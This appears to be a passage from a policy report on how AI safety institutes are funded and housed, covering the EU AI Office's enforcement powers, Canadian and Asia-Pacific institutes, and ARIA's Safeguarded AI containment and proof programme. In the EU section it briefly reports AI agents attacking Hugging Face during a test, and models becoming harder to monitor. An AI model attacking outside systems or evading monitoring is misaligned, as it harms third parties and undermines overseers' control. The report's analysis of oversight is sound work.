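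The growth figures are far larger, but most of them are not budgets:

| Item | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | €46.5 million | Public money for the office, before enforcement began |
| "Single market, innovation and digital" in the EU's 2027 budget | €22.0 billion | Public money, for much more than AI |
| Seven AI gigafactories | About €30 billion | Money the EU is "mobilising" |
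| InvestAI | €200 billion | Money the EU promised in 2025 to "mobilise" |
| "Tech sovereignty" | At least €500 billion | The Commission's estimate of the investment needed |

The €22.0 billion is the only growth figure in the table that is certainly public money. It comes from The Brussels Times' *EU strikes deal on €211.5b 2027 budget amid taxpayer burden concerns* and covers a part of the budget that includes Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, and Digital Europe, which pays for computing and digital skills. That part also funds space and transport projects, so the €22.0 billion is only an upper limit on its AI spending. The estimated €11 million for enforcement staff is about 0.05% of that total.

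When the EU promises to "mobilise" money, the total usually includes private investment that public money is supposed to attract. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, used the word for the €200 billion of InvestAI at the Paris summit in February 2025. A record of France's National Assembly mentions her promise next to President Macron's announcement of €109 billion for France, and labels only the French figure as private. She used the word again in November 2026 for the gigafactories, very large computing centres for AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Dividing any of these totals by the AI Office's budget would therefore exaggerate how much more public money is spent on growth than on the office. The gap in public spending is still likely to be very wide, since one large computing centre costs more than the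 office.

The Commission has proposed a long-term EU budget of €1.826 trillion for 2028 to 2034. That is about two-thirds more than the current seven-year budget of about €1.1 trillion, though inflation accounts for some of the increase. Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and the three Nordic members think the proposal is too high, according to 24 Chasa's *ЕС договори бюджет от 199,7 млрд. евро за 2027 г*, and negotiators hope to agree by the end of 2026. Pour Demain's target of 160 supervisors by 2030 falls within this budget period, so meeting it depends partly on the budget they agree.

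A larger total would not require the EU to spend more on supervision, and advocates of growth are better placed than advocates of supervision. Von der Leyen has promised a proposal for financing the €500 billion. Jim Hagemann Snabe, her special envoy for industrial AI and chair of Siemens's supervisory board, asked in November for substantial public money to speed up AI adoption. He said Europe had 12 to 18 months to set its course, according to UNN's *EU official sounds the alarm over Europe falling behind in AI*.

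The 38 enforcement posts depend on the 2027 annual budget. Negotiators from the Parliament and the member states agreed on that budget on 11 November, according to the European Parliament's *Budgetary procedure 2027* (2026). The published totals cover whole areas of spending, so they don't show whether the negotiators kept the posts.

### What the Commission can demand from developers

The AI Act requires every company that supplies general-purpose AI models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm. These include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not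 enforce them until 2 August 2026.

Christoph describes a sequence of powers. The office can start by demanding documents, such as a developer's own reports on what its model can do. If these are insufficient, or if the Scientific Panel raises an alert about a serious risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can require access to the model through the software connection that customers use, or through other means, including the source code. The Commission adopted a regulation setting out the procedure on 20 July, according to Sorainen's *European Legal Update* (2026).

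If the office finds a breach or a serious risk, it can order the developer to reduce the danger, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the market. It may negotiate first, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. This would let the two sides settle a problem without years of litigation if the promises are specific enough to check.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, and a small firm with sales of €100 million could face up to €15 million. The Commission imposes these fines directly, whereas national authorities do most of the enforcement under the EU's data protection law. Critics have accused some of those authorities of enforcing it slowly or inconsistently.

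Companies can show that they comply with the law by following a voluntary code of practice. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it. Soares reports that X accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and that Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law, and the Commission has said they can expect more requests for information.

### The first requests, August to November 2026

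The office used its new powers within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. In one set of requests, the office asked developers about the security of their models, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

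Another set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training material nor joined informal talks with the office. An office that only wanted to please developers would probably not have contacted them. But a missing summary is also the easiest breach to find, since anyone can check whether a company has published one. The risk described in the multitask model, that measurable work crowds out other work, also applies within enforcement. A small team could spend its first year on missing documents and have little time left to find out whether a company's safeguards against loss of control would work.

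In November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to a report relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

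In an open letter, several organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell called for tougher enforcement, including evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. They also argued that the EU needs to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament and an ally of von der Leyen, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like.

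It is too early to call the office slow. When the Commission's rules for very large online platforms took effect in August 2023, the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. The team enforcing those rules was also larger than the office and could draw on years of experience in competition cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a research group, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She thought such a small office should concentrate on the few companies that make the most capable models.

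The incident that critics cite most often exposed a gap in the law. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test, and the AI Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. According to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), this made enforcement over the breach unclear. More staff would not by itself have resolved the office's uncertainty about its authority.

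### The delay of the high-risk rules

The AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, which include AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit checks and medical devices. These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

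According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that technical standards were late and that countries were late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules. 72news.ru's *Страны Евросоюза сорвали сроки исполнения закона об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays a Politico report, gives some support to the second reason. It says 16 governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities, and six still had not chosen one by November 2026. Companies would have struggled to follow rules without finished standards and, in some countries, without an authority to enforce them.

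Fears about competitiveness also slowed the Act's implementation, according to the New York Times. Critics have a good argument in the AI Office's own web page, which lists the omnibus under initiatives "promoting the development and adoption of AI", next to the action plan and the adoption strategy, and describes its purpose as keeping the rules clear, simple and "innovation-friendly". So the Commission treated a change to the law the office enforces as part of its growth policy.

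The case is less damaging for the safety unit. The omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and from 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It made the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI products built on their maker's own model and AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the omnibus expanded the office's enforcement powers and created new regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out products under supervision. The safety and compliance staff gained authority, but they were also given much more work before any of the proposed posts existed.

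### Whether a law protects safety work better than a budget

A legal duty is harder to remove than the political instructions that govern the British and American institutes. To postpone the high-risk rules, the Commission had to make a public proposal in November 2025 and win the agreement of the Parliament and the member states. The process took eight months and gave opponents time to object, and the duties on frontier developers survived. The postponement also shows that a determined majority can change a statute before its main provisions take effect.

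The law's clearest advantage is access to information. A developer that refuses the AI Office can be fined, whereas a larger budget would not have let the British institute compel Anthropic to provide Mythos 5.1. The advantage is smaller before release, when testing is most useful, because of the exemption for that period. A developer can also keep a model out of the EU. In the spring, before the powers applied, Anthropic voluntarily offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model.

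A law can also get more safety work out of the same public budget, since it obliges developers to assess their models and document the results at their own expense. The office then checks what they submit, whereas a voluntary institute has to run more of the tests itself. The open letter's point about self-declarations limits this saving, though. If nobody at the office can repeat a test, a false or careless answer may pass unnoticed.

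The Act does not protect the number of people who do this checking. It allows the Commission to evaluate models, but the Commission must decide how many evaluations to run, and budget negotiators must agree to fund them. A Commission that wanted to avoid conflict could leave most of its powers unused without any change to the law. A named budget line for evaluations would therefore be useful because it would show outsiders how much the EU spends on checking developers' claims, which they cannot learn from the figure for the whole office.

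### Courting and policing developers

The general objection to dual mandates is that promoting a technology tends to weaken oversight of it, and the AI Office does both. At a meeting of the AI Act's advisory forum on 16 November 2026, the office reported on its enforcement and innovation work. Two days later, the national representatives on the AI Board heard Snabe's plans for industrial AI and then discussed how to police prohibited practices.

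The conflict may also work differently than in Britain or the United States. Most frontier developers are American, and the Commission wants Europe to depend on them less. Its growth policy therefore gives it little reason to be lenient with OpenAI or Anthropic, but a strong one to favour a European company such as the French developer Mistral. Mistral has signed the code of practice, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, advised EU leaders on AI at their November meeting in Dublin. There is no evidence that the office has favoured Mistral, but a fined American company could easily claim that it had.

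Pressure to go easy on American companies comes from outside the office. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Moving the safety unit to a department that isn't charged with promoting growth would not help much, because the commissioners who worry about trade would still decide the fines.

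Defenders of a joint office can reply that enforcement and promotion need the same rare expertise. Someone who has helped a start-up train a model on an EU supercomputer will find it easier to judge a developer's account of its training. This is plausible, but the office's experience gives it limited support. The safety unit has hired its own technical staff, mainly from cybersecurity, and the office still had trouble recruiting while the two kinds of work shared a building. The office can also get expertise from outside, as it does through the scientific panel that serves the enforcement side.

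A more radical split would turn the two enforcement units into an agency with its own budget. That would probably need new legislation, and the move would take time from an office of 72 enforcers just as it starts to use its powers. The new agency would also still be a regulator. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* points out that the British institute handles companies' confidential information while the AI Office is a regulator, and that developers may be more guarded with a body that can fine them.

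The events of 2026 do not show whether the joint office favours growth. Enforcement was cautious, and a Commission official described the aim as "constructive dialogue" with developers, but short staffing, American threats and the gap in the law could each explain the caution. The growth side was delayed too, as 72news.ru reports that Brussels postponed the €30 billion gigafactory plan because national governments needed more time for their budgets. If the Commission named the companies it questions about safety, outsiders could better judge its impartiality by checking whether European developers get the same letters as American ones.

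## Canada and the Asia-Pacific: institutes inside national AI programmes

Canada, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia all placed their safety institutes in organisations that already had other work, and most of those organisations exist partly to help industry. Unlike the European Commission, none of the six institutes can fine a developer. They are also small. Canada's started with C$10 million a year, while the British institute has £60 million.

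### Canada's C$50 million

In April 2024 Justin Trudeau, then the Prime Minister of Canada, announced C$2.4 billion of AI measures from the coming budget. The industry department itemised the package in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Appearance before the Standing Committee on Science and Research* (2025), a set of briefing notes for the AI minister:

| Part of the package | C$ million | Share |
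|---|---|---|
| Computing for researchers and companies | 2,000 | 83.3% |
| AI start-ups and adoption, through regional development agencies | 200 | 8.3% |
| AI projects in small and medium-sized businesses | 100 | 4.2% |
| Support for workers affected by AI | 50 | 2.1% |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 | 2.1% |

The five parts add up to the announced total. The institute's money covers five years. The institute opened that November inside the industry department, where a small office sets the research agenda and deals with other countries. Two other organisations run most of the research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research charity, gives scientists grants for projects they propose. The National Research Council, the government's own laboratory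 network, carries out projects that the government chooses.

By December 2025 the CIFAR stream had produced ten short, risky projects and two longer ones, and the Research Council had started thirteen. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that CIFAR awarded C$2.4 million in 2025, about a quarter of the safety institute's average annual budget. Many of the projects are not closely related to testing frontier models. One of the longer CIFAR projects deals with AI-generated material in the courts, and the other with models that treat speakers of minority dialects unfairly. The Research Council's work includes detecting deepfakes and making automated robots safe, though it also covers new benchmarks and the risks of autonomous agents. This is a reasonable programme for a country with strong university researchers, but it means the 2.1% overstates what Canada spends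 on the kind of testing that the British institute does.

The Research Council also has a dual role, since it runs the C$100 million scheme in the table that helps smaller businesses build and adopt AI. That scheme's budget is twice that of the entire safety institute. At the launch, the council's president, Mitch Davies, said it would work on AI systems "crucial to government priorities and Canada's innovation objectives". Council staff could easily come to treat safety as a service to adoption. They may also know more about how AI fails in ordinary firms than staff at a separate institute would.

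No statute protects Canada's AI safety institute. The government presented it in 2024 as a companion to the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, but that bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued.

### A minister for AI

Mark Carney, who succeeded Trudeau, appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first AI minister in May 2025. Solomon is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation and is also responsible for the development agency for southern Ontario. The briefing notes list three government aims related to growth: building computing infrastructure, helping Canadian AI companies grow and speeding up adoption. The fourth aim is to promote trust.

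Carney launched a new national strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. It commits C$2.3 billion, including another C$50 million for the safety institute, according to *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending but few details* (Riehl, 2026). The institute's share is 2.2%, almost the same as in 2024. A fund that helps companies pay for computing gets C$700 million, fourteen times the institute's amount. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) reports that the safety institute and Canada's three national AI institutes, which do research and help companies commercialise it, share more than C$200 million. The safety institute's C$50 million is less than a quarter of that total.

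The strategy sets no period for the new C$50 million. If the government spends it over five years, the institute will have about C$20 million a year until the first grant runs out, and then C$10 million again.

The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) set targets of raising business adoption of AI from just over 12% to 60% by 2034 and creating 250,000 jobs through the strategy within five years. In the strategy, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed the safety institute's tasks without any numbers: tracking new risks, doing technical research and evaluating models openly. As in the multitask model, only the growth work is easy to measure. The department makes the familiar argument that safety builds trust, which increases adoption. The Canadian Union of Public Employees criticised the strategy for giving too little protection to workers whose jobs AI may change (the Western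 Standard's *Federal government launches national AI strategy with plans for supercomputer*).

Despite Solomon's growth brief, the institute's committed funding has doubled under him so far. He has also made it more prominent and given it work that its founders probably did not expect. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker from ChatGPT the previous June over worrying conversations but had not told the police. After meeting OpenAI's chief executive in March, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine the company's model and advise his office, according to Global News' *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

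On 10 April Solomon announced that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report (CityNews' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026)). Twenty days later he said that the institute was still working out exactly what it would get, which involved negotiating over sensitive information about algorithms. He also wanted to see the information before deciding on regulation (Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating*). A minister can evidently get a company's attention after a disaster, but the institute still had to bargain for evidence, and OpenAI's cooperation affected how soon Solomon could decide on rules for the company.

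Solomon had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, because Canada's growth policy favours Canadian companies. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, would be a harder test of the institute's independence. In August 2025 the government signed an agreement with Cohere to explore using its products in public services, partly to build up a domestic supplier. The safety institute has its own agreement with Cohere on research and testing. If the institute's testers found a serious flaw, they would have to report it to a department that wants Cohere to succeed. Nothing suggests that they have softened a finding, but publishing the agreement's terms on who decides what to release would make their findings easier to trust.

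On 3 December 2026, days after an apparent attack on a federal export control system, Solomon announced C$2 million for the institute's research on cyber defence (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026). The government had said the attackers used AI. Small grants like this are welcome, but a team funded after each incident will struggle to plan.

### India: partner universities in place of a laboratory

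India's institute belongs to the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year growth programme. In March 2024 the cabinet approved ₹10,371.92 crore for the Mission, according to PMINDIA's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem*. A crore is ten million, so the total is about ₹104 billion. The Mission has seven parts, or "pillars", and the one called Safe and Trusted AI pays for safety work. A government answer in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of parliament, divides the money as follows:

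| Component | ₹ crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Start-up financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| Skills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

The Safe and Trusted AI pillar gets a fifth of what the government set aside for overheads and contingencies. It received no new money when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister for electronics and information technology, announced the institute on 30 January 2025. The pillar's allocation was ₹20.46 crore in an answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024) the month before, and it was the same a week after the announcement. Officials could later move funds from other pillars to the institute, or from the institute to other pillars, since the same division of the electronics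 ministry runs the whole Mission.

The institute uses a "hub-and-spoke" model and has no central laboratory. The ministry's IndiaAI division, the hub, chooses themes and selects projects. Universities, research institutes and companies, the spokes, do the research with their own staff. The first projects covered machine unlearning (making a trained model forget particular data), synthetic data, bias, ethical frameworks, privacy, explaining models' decisions, and tools for testing and auditing AI systems. Most of this work is closer to fairness and privacy than to the tests for hacking or weapons knowledge that the British institute focuses on.

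The model has advantages when the budget is small. The government does not have to compete with AI companies for full-time staff or pay for a building, and it can use specialists in several cities. Vaishnaw wanted research based on Indian data and on the country's social and linguistic diversity. Researchers across India are better placed to do this research than a single office in Delhi, and few foreign institutes would do it.

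The weakness is a lack of continuity. A university team may invent an excellent way to remove personal data from a model, publish it and then break up when the grant ends, but frontier testing has to start again with every new model. A partner university could do this testing under a long contract, but ₹20.46 crore comes to only about ₹4.1 crore a year. At an assumed ₹50 lakh (₹5 million) for each specialist, that would employ eight people and leave almost nothing for computing or the other projects.

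Even the Mission's larger budget figures are subject to revision. The government budgeted ₹552 crore for the whole Mission in 2024–25, then cut the estimate to ₹173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. It allocated ₹2,000 crore for the following year. The computing part of the Mission soon sped up. The Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, reported in December 2025 that the Mission had obtained 38,000 GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models, against a first target of 10,000.

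### Four other hosts

Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia each chose a different kind of host:

| Country | Host | Published money or staff | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information Technology Promotion Agency | About 23 staff | Government decision |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | 10–20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff, as first planned | Government decision, later a statute |
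| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | Government designation |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | Ministerial announcement |

**Japan.** The host agency promotes information technology, but it also works on cybersecurity and runs national examinations for IT engineers, so it is better suited to safety guidance than a body that only hands out subsidies. The institute has a council, a steering committee and a secretariat with six teams, a large structure for about 23 people. In September 2024 it published two guides. One explains what to check when evaluating an AI system and covers ten subjects, including toxic output, privacy and robustness. The other covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The guides fit the institute's decision not to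 do its own research and development. They help a Japanese company test its chatbot, but they give the government no information about what the newest American model can do.

**South Korea.** The safety institute is housed in a state research institute best known for telecommunications, so its staff work alongside engineers. Its planned staff of at least 30 was larger than Japan's. In July 2025 it took part in the international network's joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Few outsiders can judge how well an agent protects sensitive information in Korean, so even a modest team can contribute. But an engineering institute's success normally depends on other people adopting its technology, so its managers may be less likely to welcome negative test results.

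**Singapore.** The government made an existing centre its AI safety institute in May 2024. The centre had opened two years earlier to work on digital trust, which includes ways to share data without exposing private information. Araujo and colleagues list $37 million of set-up money from 2022 and describe its later funding as unclear. If those are American dollars, the sum is roughly S$50 million, or S$10 million a year for five years. Much of the "AI safety" budget may therefore be money that Singapore had already promised for a wider purpose. The centre's influence comes mostly from organising joint work, such as the network's tests of how models behave in different languages, which it led with Britain. These tests are useful to Singapore because it has four official languages, and a safeguard that works in English may fail in Malay.

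Australia's institute, the newest of the six, is part of the department responsible for industry policy. The institute's budget averages about A$7.5 million a year. Its general manager, Kate Conroy, also leads work on responsible AI in the Royal Australian Air Force. Before the institute existed, the department led the network's research on AI-generated content together with Canada. The network published an agenda for that research in July 2025, four months before the minister announced the institute. The Canadian institute's official web page, *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, also mentions a memorandum on cooperation between the two countries.

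In 2024 Araujo and colleagues thought a "second wave" of institutes might give innovation more weight alongside safety, an approach that could particularly appeal to developing countries. They had France and India in mind. India has since shifted towards innovation more fully than any of the others, and Canada and Australia have done so to a lesser degree.

### Promotion and safety in one law

Japan and South Korea have each passed a general AI law that combines promotion with safeguards.

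Japan's parliament passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025. Most of the Act promotes the research, development and use of AI through support for computing facilities, training and education. It also created an AI Strategy Headquarters, made up of the Cabinet under the Prime Minister, to prepare a national plan. The safety provisions are mild. The government must draw up guidelines in line with international norms, and it can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then give companies guidance or advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but the Act has no fines. It does not mention the safety institute, whose existence still depends on a 2024 government decision.

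South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since 22 January 2026, goes further in both promoting and regulating AI. It directs the government to support research, training data, data centres and adoption by smaller firms. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content, manage the risks of "high-impact" uses such as health care, and identify and reduce risks in the largest systems. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly the price of a family car, and the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

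The Korean Act also has an article listing the safety institute's tasks, such as analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, so a minister cannot drop a subject by press release, as Peter Kyle did in Britain. But the article provides only that the science minister "may" operate an institute, and it sets no budget. A minister who lost interest could leave the institute with almost nothing to do without breaking the law.

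Putting the promotion and restraint of AI in one bill helps politically, because legislators who want data centres also have to vote for the safeguards. This does not always work, as the stalled Great American AI Act shows. Once such a law is in force, a ministry with legal duties both to promote AI and to restrain it has no clear rule for which duty comes first. The NRC's commissioners at least had "adequate protection" as a standard that the benefits of nuclear power could not override.

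### What a percentage does and does not show

Canada's institute receives about ten times as large a share of its national AI programme's funding as India's does, but these shares depend heavily on what else each programme funds.

Computing is the biggest problem because it costs so much more than testing. Excluding computing raises Canada's share from 2.1% to 12.5% (C$50 million of C$400 million), but India's only from 0.2% to 0.35%. Computing costs therefore explain most of Canada's low percentage but hardly any of India's.

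The share can also change while safety work stays the same. If Canada had doubled its computing budget in 2024, the institute's share would have fallen to 1.1%, but the institute could still have tested as many models. Cancelling the C$1 billion set aside for public supercomputers would have raised the share to 3.6% without paying for an extra evaluator. It might even have hurt the institute, if its researchers had hoped to use the machines.

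There are further traps in comparing countries:

- The totals cover different periods. The workers' programme in Canada's package runs for four years and the institute for five.
- Plans are not spending, as India's cut from ₹552 crore to ₹173 crore shows.
- "Safety" includes dialect bias in Canada, privacy tools in India and data sharing in Singapore.
- Singapore and Australia did not announce their institutes as part of one large package, so there is no obvious total to divide by.

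Safety's share of a budget is most informative when ministers funded all the parts together from the same pot. India's cabinet approved every part of the Mission at once and could have given safety a few crore more with no visible effect on the other parts, so the share is some evidence of the cabinet's priorities. It doesn't show whether the amount is enough. Better measures of that are how many specialists the institute employs, how many models it examines before release, and how often it has to drop a test because it lacks computing or access. Most of the six institutes publish too little information to assess these.

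### Shared staff and a seat at the table

The best defence of these arrangements is that a small country cannot afford a copy of the British institute and does not need one. A separate body has fixed costs, such as a director, accountants, lawyers and secure rooms. If these came to A$2 million a year, they would take up 27% of the Australian institute's budget, but only about 3% of a budget eight times as large. An institute inside a department or a university gets most of these from its host.

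Araujo and colleagues also report the criticism that safety institutes may duplicate existing organisations, particularly standards bodies. Institutes avoid some of this duplication by using their host's people. Canada's department can call on National Research Council engineers for a few months at a time, and CIFAR already knew which academics to fund.

The international part of the argument is strong too. Canada contributed work in Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu to the multilingual tests that Singapore and Britain led. Each member could see results in many languages while paying for only a few. Canada also put C$1 million into the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The money supports four Canadian projects with up to C$165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Running a comparable programme alone would have cost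 far more and attracted fewer good applicants.

Membership of the network, however, does not depend on how a country organises its testers. Australia was leading research for the network before it had an institute, Kenya joined without announcing any details of one, and India has an institute but is not a member. Members need a few competent people with time to take part. That makes a separate organisation look less necessary, but it also means that a country does not have to place its institute in a growth ministry to join.

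Shared tests are also a poor substitute for access to models. When Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, which has more staff and money than any of these six, no joint exercise could replace the missing results. Small countries will usually depend on what larger ones choose to share, and larger ones may be slow to share their most sensitive findings. Solomon and Carney want an international board for AI modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. In December 2026, Solomon said the board was urgently needed but would not confirm that anyone had agreed to set it up.

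When two employers share staff and disagree about their time, the one with the larger budget will usually get its way. A National Research Council engineer halfway through a safety project may be asked to help a manufacturer adopt AI, and the manufacturer will complain if nobody comes. A small country could deal with most of this risk at little cost by setting aside a specific sum for testing and a minimum number of staff whom the host cannot reassign. Canada and Australia already publish such a sum, but neither has announced a rule about reassigning staff.

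## Safety research paid for by innovation agencies

Public money for AI safety research also comes from agencies whose main purpose is to fund new technology. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. That is more than the £40.5 million announced for AISI's three grant schemes, a sum that includes money from companies and charities. AISI runs its schemes with partners that include research councils and AI companies, so the schemes combine safety-institute funding with innovation funding.

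### Mathematical guarantees for AI systems

Safeguarded AI is an attempt to replace some testing with proof. ARIA originally planned to keep a frontier model contained and use it to produce narrower AI systems, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety for one setting, such as balancing an electricity grid. The plan did not involve proving anything about the frontier model itself.

A guarantee of this kind needs a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, called a world model. It also needs a specification of acceptable behaviour. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's current plan, gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. The last requirement is a certificate, which is evidence, checkable by a small, trusted program, that the system meets the specification.

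A Lyapunov function is a well-known type of certificate. It assigns a number to every possible state of a system, with the lowest number for the state the operators want. If the controller always makes the number fall, the system has to settle into that state. Finding a suitable function for a neural network that controls a power grid may be extremely hard, but checking a proposed one is much easier. AI that nobody fully trusts can therefore search for the function, as long as the checker is reliable.

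The proof is reliable only if the world model and the specification are adequate. If engineers prove that a controller keeps a grid stable whenever one transmission line fails, and a storm then brings down two, the grid can go dark even though the proof was correct. Ammann accepts that better verification shifts the need for trust onto specifications and assumptions, and part of the programme builds tools to help people audit them. Another part funds social scientists to study who should decide how much risk is acceptable.

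Proofs have already worked for ordinary software. About a decade ago DARPA, the American defence research agency, ran a programme that produced formally verified software for real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. Proofs have historically required far more work as systems got bigger, but ARIA is betting that AI can do most of the extra work.

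### How ARIA changed the plan

The programme had economic aims from the start. ARIA (2024) planned to spend £59 million over four years. It pointed out that balancing Britain's power grid had cost £7 billion in 2022–23, so even small improvements could save a lot. It divided the work into three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning, and applications in industry.

The machine-learning part was to be a single £18 million award to a non-profit with strong governance and security. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals, then cancelled the award in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains that frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He thought the models would soon have most of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that probably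 none of the teams would have won. The agency's chief technology officer raised the idea of stopping immediately, and the chief executive at the time agreed.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* next announced that the applications part would focus mainly on cybersecurity, and that a planned funding call for uses such as energy and supply chains would not go ahead. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, but now considered that hope disproved. It let existing projects finish, including one whose team had interviewed more than 80 people working in pharmaceutical supply chains.

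Dalrymple then became an adviser, and Nora Ammann succeeded him as director. Her May 2026 plan moves the £18 million into mathematical tools and leaves the programme with two parts, tools and applications. In it she also drops the early goal of an international consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", because she thinks such a consensus is now less likely to come in time. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

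In September 2026 ARIA began accepting proposals from teams that will use AI to write security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will try to break what they build. These attacks could produce better evidence than a published proof, because they may reveal a danger that the specification left out. ARIA has funded more than twenty teams to work on the underlying theory, but as of November it had not announced the winners of its previous cybersecurity call. It is not yet known whether AI can make such proofs practical for large systems.

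The changes show a strength and a weakness of this kind of funder. ARIA stopped paying for something it no longer thought useful, which might have been harder for a body with a fixed list of tasks. But the programme has also moved some way from making powerful AI safe towards making computers secure, and ARIA has moved it from the research area "Mathematics for Safe AI" to "Trust Everything, Everywhere". Like the Budget's Cyber Shield, the new work can reduce harm from AI-assisted attacks, but it would help less if a model caused harm other than by hacking.

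### Grants with AISI as the judge

AISI's three schemes pay outside researchers:

| Scheme | Announced | Money | Size of each grant | Applications | Projects announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | £8.5 million, with £4 million for the first phase | Up to £200,000 | Over 300 | 20 |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Over 100 in three months | No list found |
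| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Over 800 | 60 |

The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on protecting hospitals, markets, workplaces and other parts of society from the effects of AI, not on making the models safer. When ministers announced the grants, they also promised money for research on AI's benefits, such as higher productivity, according to Computer Weekly. The first phase no longer included that goal when applications opened. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, limits the work to finding weaknesses in society's defences, gathering evidence about them and testing remedies.

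The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, which funds business innovation, ran the selection. Both are part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* reports that more than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82. An expert panel, chaired by the chief technology officer of a cybersecurity company, then assessed those, and AISI made the final choice.

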